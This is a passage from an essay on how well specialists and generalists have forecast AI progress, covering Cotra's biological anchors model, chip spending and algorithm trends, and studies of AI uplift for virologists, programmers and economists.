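Hanson extrapolated each subfield of AI separately, but other forecasters have combined estimates of several components into one date for AI as a whole. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" model, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released in 2020. Cotra was nearly right about chip prices and spending but greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, and her date of around 2050 now looks much too late. Specialists might not have corrected her, because chip engineers have often predicted the end of progress in their own field too early, and leading algorithm researchers disagreed about what their methods could achieve.

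### Moore's law and its predicted end

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He expected this to continue for ten years, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Engineers have predicted the end of this trend, known as Moore's law, for most of its history, usually because they saw a physical obstacle ahead.

In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology calculated that a transistor's channel couldn't be much shorter than a quarter of a micrometre. Manufacturers passed that length in the late 1990s. Moore wrote in 1995 that he had never been able to see more than a couple of chip generations ahead in any detail, yet new generations kept arriving. In 2015 he expected the trend to end within about ten years. These forecasts took the inside view, concentrating on unsolved problems.

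Chip specialists have been too optimistic as well. Around 2000, Intel hoped that a new processor design would eventually run at 10 gigahertz. The design peaked at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 because faster chips ran too hot. Designers then put several processors on each chip instead of making one processor faster. They took this approach much further in graphics chips, which AI developers later adopted.

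A correct forecast of the end of Moore's law would have revealed less about AI than it seems to, because the computation used to train AI also grew through higher spending and longer training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in 2022 that the amount of computation a graphics chip could do per dollar was doubling about every two and a half years, or growing 32% a year. According to later Epoch data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year. If chips had stopped improving, spending and longer runs would still have increased training computation about 2.7-fold a year.

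### How much developers would spend

Spending contributed more to the growth in computation than better chips did, and both groups in the 2022 tournament forecast slow growth in spending. The organisers asked how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar compared the answers with projections that Epoch published in May 2023:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
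|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91% |

About a third of these "experts" worked in fields other than AI, so the comparison doesn't test hardware specialists. It also doesn't test people who know how technology companies decide on large investments, who may have been the most relevant specialists for this question.

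Spending grew faster than even Epoch projected. In 2024, Epoch researchers estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch later found that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to a reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* That figure covers all AI chips, not only those used in the largest training run, and includes improvements in the chips.

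The forecasters' growth rates look worse than they were because they are averages from 2024 to 2050. At the recent pace of 91% a year, spending on a $60 million training run would reach about $1.3 quadrillion after 26 years, more than ten times the world's current annual output. So a forecaster could reasonably have expected rapid growth for a few years and very little afterwards. Epoch also had research that the tournament participants couldn't have read in 2022.

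The forecasts for 2024 are easier to judge. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running. Estimates of the training cost range from about $40 million to more than $100 million, depending on which expenses they include. Superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was therefore probably lower than what OpenAI had already spent on GPT-4.

The teams' written explanations help show what went wrong. One team pointed out that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Another expected the end of "easy money" at technology companies to limit spending. Some thought cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce the cost of training, but developers used the savings to train larger models.

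One team based a more technical argument on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla model, which had shown that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The team reasoned that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would run out of suitable data, so developers would train smaller ones and use less computation. The Chinchilla result was correct, and few people outside the field knew about it. But it led the team to a wrong forecast about investment, because developers responded by finding more data and continued to increase computation. Participants who forecast higher spending mentioned competition between rich companies, which they could have known about without reading machine-learning papers.

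Cotra had done better two years earlier. She assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on one training run by about 2025, but the real figure was probably several hundred million. She wasn't a hardware specialist, but she estimated what developers could afford from technology companies' budgets and the cost of past megaprojects.

### The brain as a yardstick

Forecasters can use computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if they also know how much is enough. The human brain is the only known system with human abilities, so several forecasters have tried to estimate how much computation it performs.

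In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith produced the most thorough of these estimates for Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. One of his four methods starts from the synapses, the connections through which neurons send electrical pulses called spikes:

operations per second = number of synapses × spikes per second × operations needed to imitate one spike at a synapse

Carlsmith used 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 operations per spike. Multiplying the lowest values gives 10¹³ operations per second, and multiplying the highest gives 10¹⁷.

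Another method scales up from a part of the nervous system that computers can imitate, such as the retina. A third estimates the most operations the brain's energy supply could support, and the fourth is based on how much information neurons can send each other. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

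Neuroscientists supplied most of the facts, but they disagreed about how much of the activity inside a neuron matters. If a neuron's branches perform their own calculations, imitating one spike takes many more operations. Carlsmith had to decide how much weight to give each view, which is closer to a generalist's work than to a neuroscientist's. He also warned that matching the brain would take the right software as well as enough computation, and that the software might be very hard to create. A single Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but nobody could have turned one into a human-level AI that year.

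Neuroscientists are much more cautious when asked about copying a brain. In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores long-term memories. About 70% agreed that memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but respondents reached no consensus on which finer details matter. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a working emulation could in theory be built from the structure of a preserved brain.

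They also estimated when a whole brain would first be emulated, with median dates of 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Researchers mapped the connections between the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, so respondents expected it to take about 60 years to get from a wiring diagram to a working emulation. Their caution probably reflects knowledge of how much the diagram leaves out. Neither research background nor expertise significantly affected whether respondents thought memories could be extracted from a brain's structure, which suggests that knowing more about the subject didn't bring them closer to agreement.

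The date of 2125 would be a poor forecast of human-level AI, because it assumes that developers must copy a brain.

### Myers and Kurzweil

In a public argument in 2010, people also confused understanding the brain with building AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome contains only about 800 million bytes. He estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes and that half of these described the brain, equivalent to about a million lines of code.

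P. Z. Myers, a developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota Morris, replied that Kurzweil didn't understand the brain. Genes specify proteins, which fold, interact and build a brain only inside living cells that respond to their surroundings, so the genome doesn't describe a brain the way a program describes a calculation. Building a brain from the genome would therefore require reproducing a great deal of chemistry and development that isn't written in it.

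Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed starting from the genome, only using it to limit how complex the initial design could be. He also said that press reports had given the wrong date, and that he expected scientists to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one.

Myers knew far more about biological development than Kurzweil, and his objection to counting lines of code was strong, but he was disputing a claim about understanding the brain, not a forecast about AI. Kurzweil had predicted since 1999 that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. That date looked extreme in 2010 but is now close to many serious forecasts, even though scientists haven't reverse-engineered the brain. Rejecting it because Myers was right about genes would have been a mistake. Kurzweil still deserves little credit for his genome argument, because AI developers didn't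 use it.

Knowledge of the brain influenced AI design mostly at the beginning. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simple artificial neuron in 1943. Later, studies of vision in cats inspired the networks that made image recognition practical. But the transformer, the design behind most current language models, came from engineers trying to translate text more efficiently. These models learn mainly by predicting text and adjusting billions of numbers to reduce their errors, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains learn this way. By 2020, a forecaster needed to know whether making networks larger would keep improving them, and experiments on the networks themselves were more informative about that than studies of neurons.

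### Measuring better algorithms

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI measured how much algorithms for image recognition had improved. They retrained leading models published from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

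Language models improved faster. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the gain from new training techniques and better data at about 3-fold a year, so the computation required halves in less than eight months. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task. By 2019, researchers had found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet, while the hardest tasks left much more room for improvement. Later research found that the apparent rate of progress can vary tenfold depending on the kind of task measured.

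The specialists at OpenAI measured their own task carefully, but it was the wrong task for forecasting the most advanced AI. A hardware forecast has a similar problem if it uses transistor counts when training cost matters more. Component specialists measure what they can compare over time, so a forecaster who borrows their figure has to decide whether it applies to the whole system.

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast the same image-recognition measure. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' answers implied progress of 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year, and the experts' answers 1.4- to 1.7-fold. Some participants extrapolated the 44-fold gain and expected it to reach about 380-fold by 2024 and almost 10,000-fold by 2030. Others thought such a rate was hard to sustain and would return to a lower average. One team noticed that nobody had submitted new results to OpenAI's public list and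 took this as a sign that researchers had lost interest in efficiency.

These forecasts may have been reasonable for image recognition, where researchers had moved on to other problems, but they were too low for language models, which the question didn't mention. Both groups answered the question they were asked, but anyone who used their answers in a model of AI as a whole would have made the same mistake as Cotra.

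### What language models would "never" do

Some algorithm specialists have forecast what a method could never achieve. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made such a forecast in a January 2022 interview. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, but LeCun believed that no text explained this, so even a far more powerful language model, which he called "GPT-5000", would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object moves.

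The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made a similar mistake in the *New York Times* in March 2023. They argued that systems like ChatGPT couldn't grasp the rules of English and might misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Readers who tried the sentence soon reported that ChatGPT understood it.

Both examples came from theories about learning. LeCun thinks that a system needs experience of the physical world to predict what will happen in it, and Chomsky has long argued that people are born with much of what they need to learn language. Each theory suggested a task that seemed impossible for language models, but the models learned to do it in a way the theory had ruled out. LeCun's broader view, that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, could still be right. He could also argue that a correct answer doesn't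 show understanding, but a forecast of what AI can do has to count correct answers either way.

Such examples can't show how accurate algorithm specialists are in general, because people collect the failed predictions and forget the rest. Other specialists using the same methods were right about scaling. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that language models' errors fell smoothly as the models received more data and computation, and the company invested heavily on that basis. People with deep knowledge of neural networks have also made very different forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said in 2023 that general-purpose AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years; he had previously expected it to take 30 to 50.

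### How the biological anchors model worked

Cotra's model joined these components into a date for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the method, which has these main steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs, using Carlsmith's work.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train a neural network that performs about as much computation as the brain.
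3. Reduce this requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Forecast how much computation a developer could afford each year, from the price of chips and willingness to spend.
5. Find the year in which developers can afford enough.

Because the second step was so uncertain, Cotra used several "anchors". One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another was the total performed by all animal brains during evolution. The most important anchors treated the model as a brain-sized network that had to learn tasks of different lengths. Each attempt at a year-long task takes much more computation than an attempt at a one-second task. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a range of possible requirements.

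Ignoring the range, the final calculation is a division:

years needed = orders of magnitude still to gain ÷ orders of magnitude gained each year

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. In Cotra's model, human-level AI would take about 12 orders of magnitude more, according to Astral Codex Ten. With her own inputs, the model gave about an 8% chance that developers could afford the necessary computation by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

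### Locating the error

Most of the model's structure has held up well. Developers have continued to improve AI mainly by using more computation, and the gains from better algorithms have behaved roughly like a multiplier on it, as Cotra assumed. The rates of growth were the problem. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's model, and a successor that Tom Davidson published in 2023, with Epoch's figures:

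| Component | Growth per year in the models | Epoch's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Computation in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 follows from dividing 3.6 by 1.3.) The computation figure was too low partly because the models left out the trend towards longer training runs. A simple calculation shows how much each error mattered. If the gap is 12 orders of magnitude and growth never slows:

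| Growth rates used | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Those in the models | 22 |
| Corrected for computation only | 18 |
| Corrected for algorithms only | 13 |
| Corrected for both | 12 |

Correcting algorithms alone removes nine of the ten years of error. (Cotra's own date was later than 22 years away because she expected growth to slow once training runs became very expensive.)

The brain estimate mattered much less. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about two years at the models' growth rate, or one year at Epoch's. Even a hundredfold error in Carlsmith's figure would cause less error in the forecast than the algorithm estimate did. Astral Codex Ten reports that removing all the anchors except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network learning tasks that take hours to days, hardly changes the model's output. A neuroscientist who spent years improving the brain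 estimate would therefore have added little to this forecast.

Cotra warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. She started with Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time and lengthened it. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a fixed image-recognition test but not yet at transformative AI, and that better training might require separate progress in vision, language and movement. These arguments were sensible, but one general method turned out to improve many abilities at once.

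It is unclear whether an algorithms specialist would have done better, because in 2020 nobody had published a good measurement of how fast language-model algorithms were improving. A specialist might have known from experience that image recognition was a poor guide, or might have repeated the published figure. Marius Hobbhahn, who later headed the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly expected faster progress than Cotra did, but he had two more years of data. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty because it used single values for important quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. A range might have shown how much the forecast date depended on a number that Cotra had barely studied.

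Attributing almost the whole error to growth rates may also be too simple. Astral Codex Ten cites John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, which moved the forecast date from 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth in effective compute moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate, which reduced the computation still needed. The computation requirement therefore mattered more in Davidson's model than the simple division suggests.

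Nobody has built transformative AI, so these retrospectives can only compare the model's date with newer forecasts. The growth rates are measured, and the finding that Cotra's algorithm estimate was too low is solid, but the retrospectives can't show that a corrected model would have given the right date.

### What the critics noticed

Several people criticised the model early on, most of them not specialists in any one component. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was an elaborate way of assuming Moore's law would continue. Moore's law turned out to matter little. But Nostalgebraist also pointed out that one or two uncertain numbers could determine the result of a complicated model, and gave the algorithm estimate as a second example.

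Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that brains and evolution were poor guides to how much computation AI would need. He expected researchers to discover a new approach that the forecasting model couldn't represent, and reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would find better ones sooner. No such change has clearly happened, although since 2024 developers have gained a lot by letting AI models compute for longer before they answer. He was still right to expect an earlier date, because AI could also arrive early through existing methods, which he doubted but which have produced most of the progress.

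Another problem went largely unnoticed until 2026. Cotra's model included an estimate that neural networks were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than brains. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, a reader named David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of the comparisons behind this figure, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with AI algorithms. They would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, despite enormous improvements in algorithms in between. An algorithms specialist should be well placed to notice this kind of mistake, but the report had been public for more than five years and many specialists had read it.

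A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested another explanation for the model's date, which is that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other numbers until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader didn't suggest deliberate dishonesty and didn't know which explanation was right. Even without dishonesty, a forecast made from parts isn't independent of the forecaster's overall view if that view affects which numbers seem plausible.

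### Component forecasts that didn't add up to the conclusion

The 2022 tournament lets us compare people's forecasts of AI's components with their forecasts of whole-system milestones. In a second analysis, Hadshar put superforecasters' answers about chips, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and left the rest unchanged. The model's probability of affordable transformative AI fell to about 3% by 2030 and 20% by 2050, and its median date moved to about 2080.

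Hadshar did the same with Epoch's Direct Approach model, which estimates the required computation from the performance of language models instead of brains. This time there were also separate results for the experts:

| Inputs for spending and algorithms | Median date | Chance by 2070 in the model | Chance by 2070 when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2036 | 76% | – |
| Tournament experts | 2052 | 65% | 16% |
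| Tournament superforecasters | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |

Only the inputs differ between the rows, so the forecasts for spending and algorithms account for the whole 29-year gap between Epoch and the superforecasters. Spending growth contributed most, followed closely by algorithms. The experts' inputs were somewhat closer to what happened than the superforecasters'.

Both groups gave far lower probabilities when asked directly. They may have rejected the model's estimate of how much computation is enough, or expected other obstacles. The direct question was also stricter, because it required an economic boom, while the model only estimates when developers could train a sufficiently capable system. But such a large difference suggests that participants didn't form their overall forecasts by combining forecasts of the parts. Giving superforecasters better information about chips might therefore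 have improved their chip forecasts without changing their view of AI as a whole.

### A new component: AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's model treated algorithmic progress as steady. Davidson's model added the possibility that AI would help with its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In models like this, one component can speed up the others, and a small change in its value can change the date a lot.

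The AI Futures Project has revised its model of this component repeatedly. *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that changes since *AI 2027*, mainly in how the model represents the automation of AI research, made its median for full automation of coding about three to five years later. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in training computation and research staff to slow progress, before counting any help from AI. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

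In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier. They had started using how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. Their simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's best estimate was that AI made programmers twice as fast. The AI Futures Project treated 1.04 times as a rough lower limit, based on a METR study, while an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff had given an average of 4 times.

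The difference is large in this model, which counts a speed-up of 1.04 as 0.04 and a speed-up of 4 as 3, or 75 times as much. The two starting points are therefore more than six doublings apart. If the figure doubled every six months (an invented rate), choosing the staff's own estimate over METR's lower limit would move the date by about three years. Anthropic's employees knew their work better than anyone else, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. In METR's study, programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part because they might have to work without it.

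METR's November report offered more direct evidence. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main figures. METR combined scores from many tests into one index, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

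METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The speed-up caused by AI is then roughly:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This matches the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used. If AI caused only half of the extra speed, the result would be 1.45. AI's share matters because acceleration caused by AI can produce further acceleration, while acceleration caused by a burst of spending ends when the spending ends. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training computation couldn't explain the acceleration, but its public report leaves out the evidence, so outside specialists in hardware or algorithms can't check the step where their knowledge would be most useful.

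Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new estimate into a date for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
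| Keep only the runs of the main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

In August, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given the milestone only a 50% chance before 2029, but now they all expected it in 2027. The methods give fairly similar results, but they rely heavily on data from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They also couldn't say with confidence why their earlier model had assigned such a low probability to a speed-up like this.

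Sentinel, a generalist forecasting group that watches for many kinds of global emergency, also brought forward its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). Both Sentinel and the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts soon after METR's report, which shows that a group without a special model of AI research could respond to the evidence about as quickly as one that had spent years building such models. Because both revisions followed the same report, Sentinel's doesn't provide independent support for the AI Futures Project's.

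The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought some of these changes went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argued that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how much faster they were working. If he is right, the specialists inside the companies noticed the change first, and most other forecasters waited until an outside evaluator confirmed it. Waiting was partly reasonable, because the companies had a commercial interest in the claim.

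The AI Futures Project's revised forecasts assume that governments and companies won't slow AI development. If that assumption holds and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the project will have put too much weight on one year of data from one company. The forecasts won't resolve if governments or companies do slow development.

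## Forecasts by experts in the fields AI is entering

Virologists, programmers and economists know the work AI could take over or change, though they may not know how to build an AI system. In one study, biologists and superforecasters both expected AI to take years longer than it did to match expert virologists on a test. In two trials of 2025 models, every group of forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people at work. Economists have forecast AI's effects on growth and jobs, but nobody can score those forecasts yet.

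### Virologists and a test of their skills

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when language models would reach certain abilities and how each ability would change the risk of an epidemic. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

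One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix failed experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute thinks AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, answering long questions about biological threats.

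Neither group was close. According to the institute's summary, experts and superforecasters expected such abilities to take until 2030, but the summary doesn't give separate dates for the two groups, so we can't tell which did better. Both mostly lacked a good measurement of the models that companies were already building or about to release, which neither years in a virology laboratory nor a good record on geopolitical questions would provide.

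The mistake also affected their risk estimates. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Anyone who quoted the 0.3% after April 2025 was using an estimate that the experts would probably have raised, perhaps fivefold, if they had known the test result.

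### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomised trial with 153 beginners to measure how much language models help people at a laboratory bench, which a model's test scores don't show. Everyone had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from summer 2025.

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three:

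| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, virologists were furthest off, and biosecurity experts were in between. Everyone expected AI to help, but it made no detectable difference.

The virologists mostly misjudged the beginners, not the effect of AI. Their median forecast of the beginners' success rate was 10 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and the superforecasters' was 8 points higher, so the two groups expected AI to help by similar amounts. But the virologists thought 30% of beginners would succeed without AI, more than four times the actual share. Pamela Hinds's study of phone tasks also found that experts overestimated beginners.

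The virologists may also have overlooked how quickly the chance of failure grows with each additional task. If a beginner has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is only 6.4%. For 30% of beginners to complete all three, each task would need a success rate of about 67%. Someone who has done these tasks for years could easily consider 67% a cautious estimate for one of them.

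The order of the groups is less certain than the table suggests, because none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The gap between virologists and everyone else on the AI condition came closest to significance (p = 0.065). Parry and colleagues also ranked everyone on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If the groups had been equally skilled, the chance of finding no virologists in the top 15 would have been only about 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues call the cutoff of 15 arbitrary, so this is only moderate evidence.

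The trial's percentages correspond to only about five successes without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI, but not one as large as the forecasters expected. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been below 1%.

### Programmers and their own work

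Programmers were better placed to use what they knew, because they were forecasting their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

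The programmers first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some from leading AI companies, and paid them for accurate predictions of its result.

| Forecast or result | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
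| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers, before the work | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers, looking back | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The programmers' forecast was closer than the outside experts', but it was still in the wrong direction. Even after finishing, the programmers believed AI had saved them time.

They were better at comparing tasks. Their predicted times correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time. Their forecasts could have helped a manager choose which tasks to give to AI, but would have misled the manager about whether AI was saving time overall.

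Machine-learning experts did no better than economists, so knowing how the models worked gave them no visible advantage. Both groups may have relied on earlier experiments, since their forecasts were about midway between the 21% and 56% by which AI had sped up programming tasks in those experiments. But those tasks were artificial, such as writing a basic web server, whereas these programmers were changing mature projects that averaged more than a million lines of code.

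The slowdown may not have lasted long. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, including ten from the first. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers stayed away because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and such tasks would have shown a large benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people less willing to work without AI.

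The economists and machine-learning experts were therefore clearly wrong about the tools of early 2025, but a 38% saving might have been about right for the same kind of work a year later. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic also found that AI was speeding up software research, although it measured progress across a whole company rather than time spent on particular tasks.

People may still overestimate their own gains. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see the public work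 of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

The claim that AI slows down experienced programmers is out of date. The claim that people misjudge how much AI helps them is more likely to remain true, but the direct evidence comes from only 16 programmers. METR knows of no other study that both asked people how much AI had helped them and measured how much it had.

### Economists on growth and jobs

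Economists have to forecast AI's effects on a much larger scale, where nobody can run a trial. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios much like LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

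Participants then forecast growth and employment, both overall and in each scenario. Karger and colleagues combined the AI company staff and policy researchers into one group of AI experts:

| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | The same, after rapid AI progress | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
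| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The groups made similar forecasts, much as LEAP's categories of expert did. The largest gap was between economists and AI experts on growth after rapid progress. Even the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is far below the 30% a year that some economic writing about AI discusses.

Economists took AI into account. Their forecast of 2.5% growth for 2025–2029 was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. But they expected businesses to adopt AI slowly, as happened with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

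Economists could disagree about growth because they disagree about how capable AI will be, or because they disagree about what a given level of capability will do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the dispute was mostly about capability. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
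|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about AI capability accounted for 0.3%. For labour-force participation in 2050, the shares were 39.7% and 0.2%.

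Economists disagreed about capability despite the 0.3%. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts because they expected rapid progress to change growth only slightly. If two economists gave the scenario 6.7% and 20%, and both thought it would raise growth by one percentage point, their overall growth forecasts would differ by only 0.13 points. If both thought it would raise growth to 30% a year, their forecasts would differ by almost four points. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth.

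The 16.1% also includes disagreements that have nothing to do with AI. Even in the slow scenario, the middle half of economists' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 2.2%. Some economists were probably just more optimistic than others about the American economy.

A separate comparison supports the main finding. LEAP panellists who answered similar questions in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely, but their economic forecasts were much the same. Evidently, people can change their minds about AI's capabilities without changing their economic forecasts.

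Superforecasters were the most cautious about adoption. They expected AI to assist with 33% of US work hours in 2050 even after rapid progress, compared with 62% for economists and 60% for AI experts.

The first growth forecasts cover the period to the end of 2029, so it will take years to find out who was right. The sample may be unusual, because only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey. The survey also showed participants charts of past growth, which may have kept their forecasts close to historical levels.

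### Hinton and the radiologists

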